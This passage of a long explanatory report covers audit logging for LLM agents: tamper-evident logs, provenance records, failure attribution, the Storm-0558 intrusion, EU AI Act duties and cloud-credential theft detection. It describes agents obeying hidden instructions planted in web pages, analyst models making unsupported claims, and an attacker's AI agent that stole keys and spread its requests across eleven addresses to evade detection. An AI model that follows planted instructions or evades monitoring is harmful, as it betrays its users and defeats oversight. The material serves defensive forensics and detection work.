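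Somebody who controls the separate store can still rewrite everything in it, so the company should also give copies of the latest fingerprint to an outsider. A customer or an auditor who received "3 entries, 71d2" at noon can detect a rewritten chain because it ends in a different value, and a shortened one because it has fewer than three entries. Entries written since the last copy can still be changed without detection, so a company that sends a copy every ten minutes leaves at most ten minutes of its log exposed.

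Making tampering with a log detectable can take little processing time or storage. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a system called the Agent Flight Recorder, which combines the hashes of a batch of events into one value and can publish that value on a public ledger. In tests on synthetic data, it detected edited, deleted and reordered entries. It took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event.

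Detecting missing entries requires evidence from outside the log, such as the log of the service that the agent called. Shah and Kathrotia list actions taken through unlogged routes and attackers who flood the harness with events as open problems.

### Recording what moves between an agent's stores

Much of what goes wrong during a long task happens between tool calls. The harness condenses old messages and saves notes that it loads in later sessions, but a log of tool calls doesn't record these steps. Shah and Kathrotia therefore propose recording every movement of information between four stores. The working context is the model's current input and the model server's cache of calculations for text it has already processed. The session history is the full transcript of a run. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as files or web pages. Persistent memory holds notes kept between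 sessions.

Information moves between these stores, or to another agent, in eight ways:

| Transfer | What happens | Possible failure | What the record adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Tool output enters the context | The output contains hidden instructions | Source, trust label, hash, originating call |
| Context assembly | Rules, tool descriptions and old notes enter the context | No software enforces the written rules | Hashes of everything loaded |
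| Compaction | A summary replaces older messages | The summary omits a user's restriction | Restrictions kept and dropped, hash of the full transcript |
| Memory write | The agent saves a note | The note comes from an untrusted page | Sources, labels and writer |
| Consolidation | The harness merges notes | A note loses its source | Original notes, how much authority each has |
| Action | The agent changes the environment | Nobody authorised the change | Approval, and how often the agent has used it |
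| Rollback | The harness restores an earlier state | The server's cache still holds the abandoned text | Identifiers of the restored state and the cache |
| Delegation | A sub-agent receives part of the task | An error spreads to the sub-agent | Permissions passed on, and the result |

Shah and Kathrotia cite measurements of several of these failures. In one set of tests, summaries kept an average of 17% of the restrictions users had set. In another, merged notes lost the limits on their use in 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system. After a rollback, text left in the server's cache changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the harness had removed that text from the request.

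All eight transfers use one record format with six groups of fields:

1. The type of transfer, step, session, time and previous record's hash.
2. The component that acted, the person responsible, and the approval in force.
3. Identifiers, hashes and trust labels for everything that went in.
4. The same for everything that came out.
5. The checks that ran, their results, and the user's restrictions still in force.
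6. For actions and rollbacks, the identifiers that tie the saved state to the server's cache.

Groups 3 and 4 add the most to an ordinary tool-call record, such as the one for customer 1093, because they link each output to the inputs it came from. The harness writes the records, since the model may misreport what it read, and stores them where the agent cannot change them. Long texts are stored separately and the record keeps only their hashes, so a company can delete a transcript that contains passwords without breaking the hash chain.

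Suppose an agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction. The page is so long that the harness summarises earlier messages to make room, and the summary omits a user's restriction. The agent then saves part of the page as a note. In a later session, the harness loads the note and the agent does something the user had forbidden. A tool-call log would contain the page request and the forbidden action, perhaps weeks apart, with nothing to connect them. With the transfer records, an investigator can trace the action to the note and the note to the page, and can also find the summary that omitted the restriction.

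The two researchers tested the design on 240 multi-step runs. Half were normal, and half had a planted fault from one of six families, with 20 runs per family.

| Kind of log | Faulty runs detected | Normal runs wrongly flagged | Responsible step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry's standard AI records | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, fixed rules only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
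| Transfer records, all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The fixed rules compare hashes and identifiers without calling a model. They missed only summaries that dropped a restriction but kept every identifier, and a model has to check for those. The share of responsible steps found fell from 98.3% to 48.3% when the links between inputs and outputs were removed, and to 65.0% when the approval and cache fields were removed instead.

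These numbers don't predict performance in a real incident, because the researchers planted the kinds of fault that their own records describe, and a tool-call log cannot expose a fault in a summary. The test does show that the fields are sufficient for these six kinds of fault and add little storage or processing time. Records averaged 524 bytes. Seven of the eight transfers took a median of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds to record and check with fixed rules, and the eighth, compaction, took 81.6. The researchers have not yet tried the design on production systems.

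### Right answers without evidence

A complete log can still mislead if the analyst fills gaps with guesses. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on saved runs from a simulated bank in AgentDojo, a test environment for agents that meet hidden instructions. The researchers had asked the bank's agents to write an explanation before every tool call and list the inputs they relied on, using labels such as in-3. This list was called the Basis.

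A fixed rule picked 96 runs, of which 64 contained a suitable action. From each of those 64, the researchers took one value, such as the account number in a payment. Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, acted as analysts and answered three questions about each value: whether it appeared in the user's own request, which earlier outside records contained it, and which of those records the agent cited.

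The answer to the third question is a simple intersection:

```
C = V ∩ {m(b) : b in B}
```

V is the set of earlier records that contain the value, B is the set of labels in the Basis, and m is a table that matches each label to its record. Without m, an analyst usually cannot tell which records the agent cited.

In one case, the agent read a bill containing the recipient's account number, then paid that account. The payment's Basis was "in-3". The bill was the only earlier outside record with that number, so the natural guess was that in-3 meant the bill. Sonnet gave that answer with and without the table, and it was correct. But without the table, nothing in the evidence ruled out that in-3 was another input, such as the user's request, so the justified answer was that the evidence didn't settle the question.

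Yun and colleagues therefore scored each answer twice, once against the complete record and once against the evidence the analyst had received. In their first study, each model read all 64 cases in four versions, for 512 readings in total. The versions contained the tool log alone, the log with the agent's own account, the log with the original inputs (including the label table), or all three.

The agent's account didn't help the models find the value. Luna named every record that contained the value in 60 of 64 cases with the tool log alone, and in 55 with the account added. With the original inputs, it did so in 64 cases without the account and 63 with it. Sonnet scored 63 or 64 throughout. Luna's lower score with the account may be due to chance, since there were only 13 different banking tasks. But when the account was supplied without the table, it prompted guesses about citations. Luna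 made 27 unsupported claims, 18 of which happened to match the complete record, and Sonnet made 28, 23 of which happened to match.

The second study used another 512 readings of the same cases to isolate the effect of the label table. The table was necessary in 28 of the 64 cases, and these are the results for them with the original labels:

| Analyst and evidence | Justifiably declined | Supported answer | Unsupported answer | Unsupported but correct |
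|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, no table | 7 | 0 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna, with table | 0 | 21 | 5 | 0 |
| Sonnet, no table | 2 | 0 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet, with table | 0 | 24 | 4 | 0 |

The last column is a subset of the one before it. Without the table, Sonnet still found every location of the value in all 64 cases, so its skill at searching the log did not show how reliable its claims about citations were. The researchers also replaced labels such as in-3 with random strings, in case the familiar numbering encouraged guesses. Luna's unsupported answers fell from 21 to 14, but Sonnet's stayed at 26.

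Adding the table raised Sonnet's justified answers from 26 to 49 of 64 cases, but the number that agreed with the complete record rose only from 46 to 49. An evaluation that counted only correct answers would therefore have missed most of the improvement. Asking a second model to confirm the answers wouldn't have been reliable either, because in 11 cases both models gave the same correct but unsupported answer.

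Even with the table, the models got 12 to 16 of the 64 citation questions wrong. An ordinary program that searched for the value and looked up the labels gave the justified answer every time. It makes sense to leave such lookups to a program and have the analyst model attach record identifiers to each claim, so that the program can check them. The company also has to export the label table with the log. Even then, the Basis shows only what the agent said it relied on, which may not be what influenced it.

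The study is a limited guide to practice because it covers only one simulated bank and no human investigators. The researchers also removed the tables on purpose, so the results don't show how often real logs lack them.

### Finding the step where a run went wrong

Investigators also want to know where a failed run first went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The paper defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

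In one of these logs, the task was to count the films that appear in two top-ten lists. One agent retrieved the right table at step 12, but another misread it at step 16 and left out *Demon Slayer*. Step 16 is the decisive step, although the error became visible only at step 19, when the wrong total appeared.

People also find it difficult to identify the responsible agent and the decisive step from a log. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the logs, or 27 minutes per log, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Zhang and colleagues then tested three methods with GPT-4o. Reading the log one step at a time until an error appeared was best at finding the decisive step, with an average accuracy of 14.2%. Reading the whole log at once was best at identifying the responsible agent, at 53.5%, but on short logs it found the decisive step less often than random guessing, which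 succeeds 19.1% of the time. On the longer logs, which have up to 130 steps, no single method found more than 8.8% of the decisive steps.

Results have since improved, mainly through better methods. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that infers which steps used the output of earlier ones and follows those links back from the failure. It found the step responsible in 52.7% of all 184 logs. *DeFA* also tested three 2026 models by giving them the whole log at once, as in the original experiment, and they found only 14.7% to 17.9% of the steps. Shah and Kathrotia's harness would directly record the links that the *DeFA* system has to infer.

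Long logs remain much harder than short ones. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 55.2% on the short logs and 29.3% on the long ones. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts from the user's complaint or the task's failure. It reached 44.4% on the short logs in November. On the long ones, it found between 22% and 31% of the steps, depending on the model, and generally stronger models did no better.

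Much higher scores usually come from tests with planted errors. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) identified the exact step where the error occurred in 90.9% of runs from Who&When Pro, a later benchmark with planted errors, but in only 27.1% of runs from a collection of natural failures. The marks that Xu and Gao found in Who&When Pro's reasoning text may explain part of the gap.

Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failed runs of a customer-service agent and found that only 66 of them (11.1%) contained an action that made the goal unreachable. In the others, the agent had simply stopped too early, and by convention the point where it stopped is labeled as the decisive step. On test sets made up mostly of such failures, always choosing the last step is right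 67% to 96% of the time, without reading the log. Other runs have too many candidates for the decisive step. In another collection of 143 logs, 81.1% contained more than one error.

An approximate answer can still save an investigator time. Deng and colleagues' system picked a step within three of the labelled step in 71.7% of logs, which leaves at most seven steps to read. That would save a lot of reading in a log of 130 steps, but little in the 126 of the benchmark's 184 logs that have ten steps or fewer.

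## The duty to keep logs: the EU AI Act and the 2023 Microsoft intrusion

All of these methods work only if someone has kept a log. In May and June 2023, intruders read email that Microsoft hosted for 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, and most of the victims had no logs that could show the intrusion. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and investigators link it to the Chinese government. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts, found in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The case involved bearer tokens, though no AI agents, and companies that run agents depend on the same kinds of log.

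### Forged tokens and a mailbox log

Storm-0558 made its own tokens. An issuer normally signs each token with a secret key, and the service that receives the token checks the signature with a matching public key. The service doesn't check with the issuer that it created that particular token. Storm-0558 had somehow obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, so it could create a token in any user's name.

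Two mistakes at Microsoft let these tokens work on government mail. The company had meant to retire the key in March 2021, but it stopped replacing such keys after an outage that year and had no alarm for old ones. The key was also meant only for consumer accounts, but Microsoft's mail service checked only that a signature was valid, not that the key had authority over the account. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains that the mail developers wrongly assumed a shared software library made the second check.

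A forged token has no entry in the issuer's log, because the issuer never created it. The State Department noticed the intrusion in the mail service's log. This log, MailItemsAccessed, records each time a program opens mail. The department's security staff had used it to list the applications that normally opened mailboxes, and had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that raised an alert when any other application opened one. On 16 June 2023, the rule raised several alerts. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had given false alarms before, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day.

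The log showed that the access was unusual, but not how the intruders had got in. Microsoft at first suspected stolen passwords or compromised devices, and took ten days to discover the forged tokens. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent the first two days of its investigation collecting victims' devices, because it wrongly suspected that someone had stolen tokens from them.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later imitated the intruders' method of downloading mail and concluded that the intruders could not have avoided creating MailItemsAccessed log entries. But Microsoft supplied that log only with a premium licence, which the State Department had bought and few, if any, other victims had. Victims with the licence would also have needed to analyse the log. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, few organisations analysed this very large log in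 detail, and smaller ones would find it difficult.

Microsoft could have found the forgeries by comparing the tokens its mail service accepted with the tokens its issuer had created. The Board recommends that cloud providers store a record of each token when they issue it and check that record when somebody uses the token, as Google does where possible. This check would expose a forged token but not a stolen one, because the issuer did create the stolen token. To detect a stolen token, the defender still has to compare the service's log with the owner's.

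### What the missing logs left unknown

Microsoft told the Commerce Department on 23 June that the department was a victim, and initially reported that the intruders had taken data on 21 June. Logs later showed that the intruders had first got in on 6 June. Microsoft switched on premium logging for the department, but this recorded only new activity. The department had not had the licence before, so no earlier entries existed. Microsoft also supplied parts of other logs and some network addresses to search for, but the department still could not fully assess what it had lost. The British victims had the same gap in their logs, so their investigators could not verify what Microsoft told them about earlier activity.

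Microsoft's own records were also incomplete, because its standard practice was to keep the relevant logs for only 30 days. Microsoft dated the start of the intrusion to 15 May, but the Board heard that the intrusion may have begun earlier.

The records have a larger gap around the theft of the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about how it happened. In September 2023, it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a failed program's memory, and that Storm-0558 had probably then taken it through an engineer's account that the group had compromised in 2021. Microsoft said it had no logs of the theft because of its retention policies. In March 2024, it corrected the announcement because it had never found a crash dump that contained the key. It still considers the engineer's account the most likely route. The Board concluded that Microsoft doesn't know how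 or when the group obtained the key, and that the group may also have taken other keys.

The engineer's account was compromised between April and August 2021, at least 22 months before the State Department's alert. The Board therefore recommends that cloud providers log all access to signing keys and keep those logs while the key is in use and for at least two years after it expires. Under that rule, Microsoft would still have had its 2021 log entries in June 2023, because the key still worked. The Board suggests keeping some valuable logs for ten years.

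### Free logs, with exceptions

A month after the alert, Microsoft announced in *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* that customers with standard auditing would receive detailed logs of email access and more than 30 other types of log at no extra cost. It also doubled these customers' default retention period from 90 to 180 days. Premium customers kept their one-year default, with an option to extend it to ten years.

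CISA's *Microsoft Expanded Cloud Logs Implementation Playbook* (2025) reports that the rollout ended in June 2024. Microsoft automatically switched on all but two of the logs for its main enterprise and government licences. Several cheaper business licences included auditing but left it off by default. Accounts without an audit licence generate no audit events, according to Practical 365's *Purview Audit Standard Searches Still Malfunctioning*. The same article explains why a provider might hesitate to keep logs longer. Doubling the retention period could affect 100 million accounts, and Microsoft pays for the storage.

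The Board would go further and have every access to a customer's business data, including access by the cloud provider itself, produce a log that the customer can read free of charge for at least six months. Until such a standard exists, a company whose agents use cloud services should test that each service produces the log it expects, because a log switched on after a theft will not record it.

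### What the AI Act requires

The Board can only make recommendations, but the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires logging for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 12 of the Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 12*, says that such a system must be technically able to record events automatically "over the lifetime of the system". This phrase refers to the ability to record, while other articles set how long a company must keep the records.

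The logs have to include events relevant to three purposes, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* gives in full:

1. Identifying situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or in which somebody has substantially modified it.
2. Helping the provider monitor the system after its release.
3. Helping the deployer monitor the system in operation.

The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it. A company that builds an agent for its own use can be both.

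Article 12 lists fields only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. These systems must record when each use starts and ends, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who checked the result. For other systems, the company has to decide which events are relevant.

Article 19 requires providers to keep automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Article 26 imposes the same minimum on deployers. Both duties apply only to logs under the company's control, and other laws, especially data-protection law, may set different requirements.

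The duty covers only logs under a company's control. This matters for rented agents, because if a vendor runs the harness, most of the records may be on the vendor's servers. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, warns in its guide to Article 12 that an AI system often stays in use after the contract under which someone else logs it has ended. A deployer should therefore arrange to export the logs regularly and before the contract ends.

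### Which agents, and from when

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways, and acting on its own is not enough to qualify. The first is through a sensitive use listed in Annex III. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* summarises the fields covered as including biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The second is by being a product regulated under the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside safety assessment. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally fall under Annex III, but a coding agent like the one at Elastic normally would not, even though it can read every file on a developer's laptop.

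These logging duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them a few days beforehand. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The regulation's stated reasons for the delay are late technical standards and late national authorities. It leaves the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26 unchanged.

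Many systems already on the market by those dates will stay outside the rules, which apply to them only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption for existing systems suits agents poorly, because companies often change an agent's model, tools and instructions. Whether a new model counts as a significant change may be disputed, and a company that wants to rely on the exemption will need a dated record of every version.

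### The support agent under the law

The hypothetical support agent changes customers' addresses, which isn't one of the uses listed in Annex III. The AI Act therefore wouldn't require the company to keep any of the agent's logs, including the entry for customer 1093.

The table shows how Article 12 would apply to the records recommended in earlier sections if the Act treated the agent as high-risk. Most of the answers are interpretations because the article is so general.

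| Record | Would Article 12 require it? | What an investigator learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and agent version | Yes, to identify a substantial modification | Whether the agent had changed before the incident |
| Tool call, arguments and result | Very probably | What the agent did |
| Refused call | Probably, if it points to a risk | What somebody tried to make the agent do |
| Person who approved the call | Arguably | Who was responsible |
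| Token identifier | Not mentioned | Which entries in the service's log match |
| Origin of the request | Not mentioned | Whether the request came from the usual machine |
| Protection against later edits | Not mentioned | Whether the log is still the original |
| The database's own log | No, because another system generates it | Every use of the token, including a thief's |

The last row matters most for detecting stolen tokens. The stranger's export at 10:41 appears only in the database's log, and Articles 19 and 26 cover only logs that the AI system itself generates. The AI Act therefore doesn't require the database's operator to keep its log, though other security laws may. A company could comply fully with the Act and still be unable to compare the AI system's log with the database's.

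Article 12 never mentions credentials, so a regulator would have a hard time penalising a company for leaving the token identifier out of its logs. A lawyer could argue that the identifier is relevant to the article's first purpose, because privacy is a fundamental right, a stolen token endangers it, and the identifier helps to find the theft. That is a good reason to log the identifier, especially as it takes up only a few bytes. But engineers tend to read Article 12 as a rule about the quality of the system. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* connects the article's purposes to finding inputs that cause unwanted behaviour, detecting gradual changes in the data, and tracing a model back to its training data.

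There is a similar dispute over whether logs must record what people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual log of inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors is not enough to comply when people and AI work together. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody really exercised. This reading fits the purposes of Article 12, because a deployer can hardly monitor a system without knowing whether anyone checked its output. But the lawmakers expressly required the names of human checkers only for remote identification, which suggests that they didn't mean to require them everywhere.

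### Standards and official guidance

A technical standard could settle some of these questions by listing the fields a log should contain. In 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC circulated a draft standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970. Following an international standard creates a legal presumption of compliance with the AI Act only if the EU adopts the standard for that purpose and publishes a reference to it in its Official Journal.

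Official work in the United States offers more help than Article 12 to a company that wants to detect stolen tokens. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for AI agents, in which it asked, among other things, how to log an agent's actions reliably and tie them to the person who authorised them. National cybersecurity agencies, including those of the United States and Australia, also issued joint guidance on agentic AI in 2026, advising organisations to restrict agents' permissions and start with low-risk tasks. Neither document binds private companies.

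### Longer retention against data protection

The AI Act's six-month retention period is a minimum, and the Microsoft case suggests that it is often too short. The table shows whether a log entry from August 2021, the last month in which Storm-0558 had the engineer's account, would still have existed in June 2023.

| Rule | Retention period | Entry still there after 22 months? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's standard audit log before the change | 90 days | No |
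| Microsoft's standard audit log since the change | 180 days | No |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | At least 6 months | Only if the company chose to keep it longer |
| Microsoft's premium audit log | 1 year by default | No, unless the customer paid for more |
| US government memorandum M-21-31 (2021), for most federal agency logs | 12 months, then 18 in slower storage | Yes |
| Cyber Safety Review Board, for access to signing keys | Life of the key plus 2 years | Yes |

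But the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, allows a company to collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose and to keep it only as long as that purpose requires. An agent's log contains a lot of personal data, such as customers' messages and addresses and a detailed history of what employees asked for. The AI Act doesn't override these rules. As amended, it states that it "shall not affect" the GDPR, apart from two articles unrelated to logs.

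Defenders of long retention argue that intrusions take a long time to discover and that nobody knows in advance which log entries will matter. They can also cite the GDPR itself, which requires companies to protect personal data and report serious breaches. A company that has deleted its logs may be unable to tell a customer whether an intruder read her records. The GDPR also recognises network security as a legitimate reason to process personal data.

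Privacy advocates can reply that "it might be useful one day" is not a specific purpose and would justify keeping everything forever. Old logs also create risks, as the theft of Cursor's session records showed. Employers can easily use a security log to monitor staff, and a longer history makes this more tempting.

The AI Act gives limited support for keeping logs for long periods. A company with a high-risk system can cite a legal duty to keep the required logs for six months, but to keep them longer it has to show why the system's purpose calls for it. The support agent is not high-risk, so its owner can't rely on the Act. The owner would usually have to rely on its legitimate interest in security and weigh that against the privacy of its customers and staff.

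The company can avoid much of the conflict by setting separate retention periods for different parts of a record. To find a stranger's use of a token after two years, an investigator needs the time, the operation, the token identifier and the origin, but rarely the customer's message or the model's full input, which the company can delete within weeks. The Board similarly proposes keeping logs of ordinary access to business data for six months and reserves the longest periods for signing-key logs and a few other valuable logs.

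The shorter record is still personal data if the company can link it to an employee or customer. Replacing names with codes doesn't change that as long as someone has the list matching codes to names. The company therefore has to write down why it chose two years over one, restrict who can search the older entries, and delete them on time. If it discovers a theft, it can suspend deletion for the entries that concern the stolen token and delete the rest on schedule.

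## Cloud credentials used away from their servers

The origin in a log entry helps an investigator only if they know where the token's requests should come from. For people's tokens, investigators often have to guess, because people travel and change networks. The expected origin is clearest for the temporary credentials that a cloud provider issues to a single server, because only programs on that server should use them.

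On Amazon's cloud, AWS, a company can attach a role, which is a named set of permissions, to a server. Programs on the server then fetch credentials for that role from the metadata service, an internal address that answers only requests from that server. AWS's *Amazon GuardDuty Enhances Detection of EC2 Instance Credential Exfiltration* shows that they receive an access key identifier, a secret key, a session token and an expiry time at most six hours away. Programs sign their requests with the secret key instead of sending it, but a thief who has copied all of these credentials can sign requests from any computer. Any process on the server can fetch the credentials, including a command that an agent runs.

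### Netflix's session table

Netflix runs entirely on AWS and wanted to know when somebody used its servers' credentials elsewhere. Bengtson's *Detecting Credential Compromise in AWS* describes the method he presented as a Netflix security engineer in 2018. The method relies on CloudTrail, the AWS log that records requests along with the credential, the sender's address and the client program.

His first attempt compared every address in CloudTrail with a list of all the addresses Netflix had held in the past hour. The list had to cover many accounts and was hard to keep current, because AWS returns such lists one page at a time and limits how often a customer can request them. As the infrastructure grew, detection took more than 30 minutes.

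The second attempt needed no list. Bengtson assumed that the first use of a credential is legitimate, and built a table from the log alone:

1. When AWS issues role credentials to a server, CloudTrail gets an entry called AssumeRole that contains the server's identifier. The program adds a row for this server and role, with the address left blank.
2. When the first request with those credentials appears, the program writes the sender's address into the row.
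3. The program compares the address of every later request with the stored one, and raises an alert if they differ.
4. Each time AWS renews the credentials, the program keeps the row for another six hours. Rows for servers that no longer exist expire.

Here is how the table would work for an invented server, i-41:

| Time | Entry in CloudTrail | Sender's address | Address stored for i-41 | Result |
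|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | AssumeRole | AWS itself | None | New row |
| 09:02 | List files | 192.0.2.10 | 192.0.2.10 | Address stored |
| 09:30 | Read a setting | 192.0.2.10 | 192.0.2.10 | Match |
| 10:41 | List all secrets | 203.0.113.77 | 192.0.2.10 | Alert |

When the program starts, many servers already hold credentials that have no row, and the program has to ignore requests made with them. AWS replaces all of these credentials within six hours, so coverage is complete after that. According to tl;dr sec, a security newsletter, the method also works on old logs, so a company could use it to search for a past theft.

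If a thief used a new credential before the server did, the program would store the thief's address. "The first call wins," Bengtson told Duo, a security company. The server's own first request would then raise the alert, so the theft would still be detected. Bengtson suggests running a script that sends one logged request as soon as a server starts, which makes it less likely that the thief's request comes first.

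According to Bengtson's slides, an entry can take up to 15 or 20 minutes to appear in CloudTrail, so the alerts could not be immediate and a thief could do a lot with the credentials before one arrived.

### Where one address per server breaks down

Three kinds of legitimate traffic caused false alarms. Some requests make AWS perform further actions with the same credentials, and CloudTrail records the name of an AWS service in place of an address. Bengtson advises trusting these entries. A company can also connect its servers to an AWS service through a private endpoint, which avoids the public internet. Those requests come from a private address such as 192.168.0.22, so the row has to hold both a public and a private address. Finally, an administrator can give a running server a new address. CloudTrail records that change, so the program can look for it before raising an alert.

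A thief could get past a check on private addresses, because different companies use the same ones internally. He could set up a private endpoint in his own AWS account and give his machine the address that the defender expects.

The method cannot detect an attacker who works from the server itself, either by running commands there or by tricking a web application into sending requests for him, because the requests come from the right address. Bengtson recommends also checking the client program's name, since a tricked web application would not identify itself as one of AWS's usual libraries. An agent that obeys a hidden instruction is harder to catch, because its address and client program are both normal.

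According to tl;dr sec, Netflix later went beyond detection and blocked the use of its AWS credentials outside its own environment, treating each blocked attempt as a sign of either an attack or a developer having trouble.

### Amazon's own alerts

AWS says that only a handful of organisations have the resources to build a system like this. It sells a detection service, GuardDuty, that does similar work for any customer who switches it on. From the start, GuardDuty had an alert, which it calls a finding, for server credentials used outside AWS, but a thief could avoid it by renting a server in his own AWS account. AWS closed this gap in January 2022 by adding a finding for credentials used from another customer's account (AWS, 2022). In October 2024, it extended this finding to private endpoints in other accounts, according to a copy of AWS's notice that z0ph (2024) published.

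Agents often run in containers, which are isolated software packages that a company can start and discard within minutes, or in functions, which are small programs that the cloud runs on demand. GuardDuty covered both much later. The table combines AWS's announcements with the dates in its *Document history for Amazon GuardDuty*.

| Where the credentials belong | Alert for use outside AWS | Alert for use from another AWS account |
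|---|---|---|
| Server (EC2) | From GuardDuty's launch | January 2022 |
| Function (Lambda) | December 2025 | September 2026 |
| Container (ECS) | July 2026 | July 2026 |

These findings have high severity by default, according to AWS's *GuardDuty IAM finding types*. The severity drops to medium if the other account is affiliated, meaning that the same GuardDuty administrator monitors both. By these definitions, a thief who uses the credentials on another server in the same account triggers neither finding. Netflix's table would reveal this use if the two servers have different addresses.

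GuardDuty can also raise false alarms when legitimate traffic takes an unusual route. Some companies send their cloud traffic through a gateway in their own building, so it seems to come from outside AWS. Others route traffic from many accounts through one central account, so it seems to come from an unrelated account. AWS recommends suppressing these alerts with a rule that matches both the type of finding and the gateway's address or the central account. Such a rule also hides the use of stolen credentials by anyone who can send traffic through that gateway.

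GuardDuty's machine-learning model can also suppress alerts without a rule. If activity from the same outside machine or account continues, the model starts to classify it as expected and the findings stop. This spares a company daily alerts about its own gateway, but if nobody reads the first alert about a thief, there may not be another, at least until the model reassesses that source. A company should therefore send each new finding to a person promptly and keep a copy outside GuardDuty.

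Usuda (2026), in *[Update] Amazon GuardDuty Can Now Detect Misuse of Leaked Amazon ECS Credentials*, tested the new container alerts by copying credentials out of a running container and using them on a computer outside AWS. His requests to list users and storage areas both failed for lack of permission, but GuardDuty still raised the alert. He then started GuardDuty's automatic investigation, which took six minutes. It found that one access had come from AWS's Tokyo region and another, three to four minutes later, from an outside address with a macOS client. It also searched the seven days on either side and found no related activity. AWS's *Amazon GuardDuty AI-powered investigations accelerate threat response (Preview)* (2026) presents the tool as a remedy for alert fatigue, in which analysts receive so many alerts that they stop examining them properly.

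All these alerts depend on the credential being tied to a particular server. The owner of a permanent access key may use it anywhere, such as on a laptop and a build server in the same day. For such keys, GuardDuty relies on weaker evidence, such as unusual requests or, since March 2026, signs from Amazon's own intelligence that someone has compromised the key.

### Eleven addresses in 22 seconds

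On 10 May 2026, an attacker broke into an internet-facing server that ran marimo, a program for interactive Python notebooks. Clark (2026), in *AI agent at the wheel*, an account by the security company Sysdig, gives these times:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:23:44 | The attacker connects to the notebook server |
| 18:24:14 | He starts collecting credentials from files and environment variables |
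| 19:26:31 | First AWS request with a stolen key |
| 19:26:52 | First request for an SSH key, a login key for other servers, in AWS's store of secrets |
| 19:30:30 | First login to an internal gateway server with that SSH key |
| 19:32:23 | Last of eight sessions there copies tables from an internal database |

The whole intrusion took about 69 minutes, although Sysdig's summary puts it at under an hour. Clark concludes that a language-model agent ran the later stages. His evidence includes a planning note in the middle of the commands and a query for a database table whose name had not appeared anywhere on the server.

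The agent asked for the stored SSH key twelve times in 22 seconds through eleven addresses, all belonging to Cloudflare, whose Workers service runs customers' small programs in data centres around the world. Clark writes that this defeated detection by source address. That is true of a rule that counts requests per address, because no address sent more than two, but a rule that counts addresses per key would have counted eleven in under half a minute, which is much more suspicious than twelve requests from one place. Netflix's method would have raised an alert at the first request if the key had belonged to one server, but keys in files and environment variables often don't.

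The attack's speed was a bigger problem for the defender. Less than six minutes passed between the first AWS request and the last database query. If CloudTrail entries had arrived 15 minutes late, as they could in 2018, even a perfect detection rule would have raised its alert too late to protect the database.

### Other signs of a wrong origin

A defender who doesn't know which address a token should be used from has to rely on less direct evidence, and the simplest is a fixed list of addresses. A list of known bad addresses catches careless thieves, but it can't sensibly include all of Cloudflare's addresses, because they also carry a lot of ordinary traffic. Microsoft also warns that attackers on commercial virtual private networks (VPNs) change address easily, so blocking the one in the alert may achieve little. A list of permitted addresses is much stronger, and some services can restrict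 a token to such a list, as the Salesloft Drift case will show, but it works only while the owner knows every address the agent may use.

The network owner, the company that holds a block of addresses, changes less often than the address. An Amazon server that gets a new address usually still has an Amazon one, so a request from Cloudflare's network stands out. Elastic's detection rule *AWS Access Token Used from Multiple Addresses* combines this signal with others. Every 15 minutes, it groups each key's recent use into half-hour windows and counts the addresses, network owners, cities and client programs. By default, it alerts only if a key was used from at least two addresses, two network owners and two cities, and with more than one AWS service. The rule covers individual users' keys, not those of server roles.

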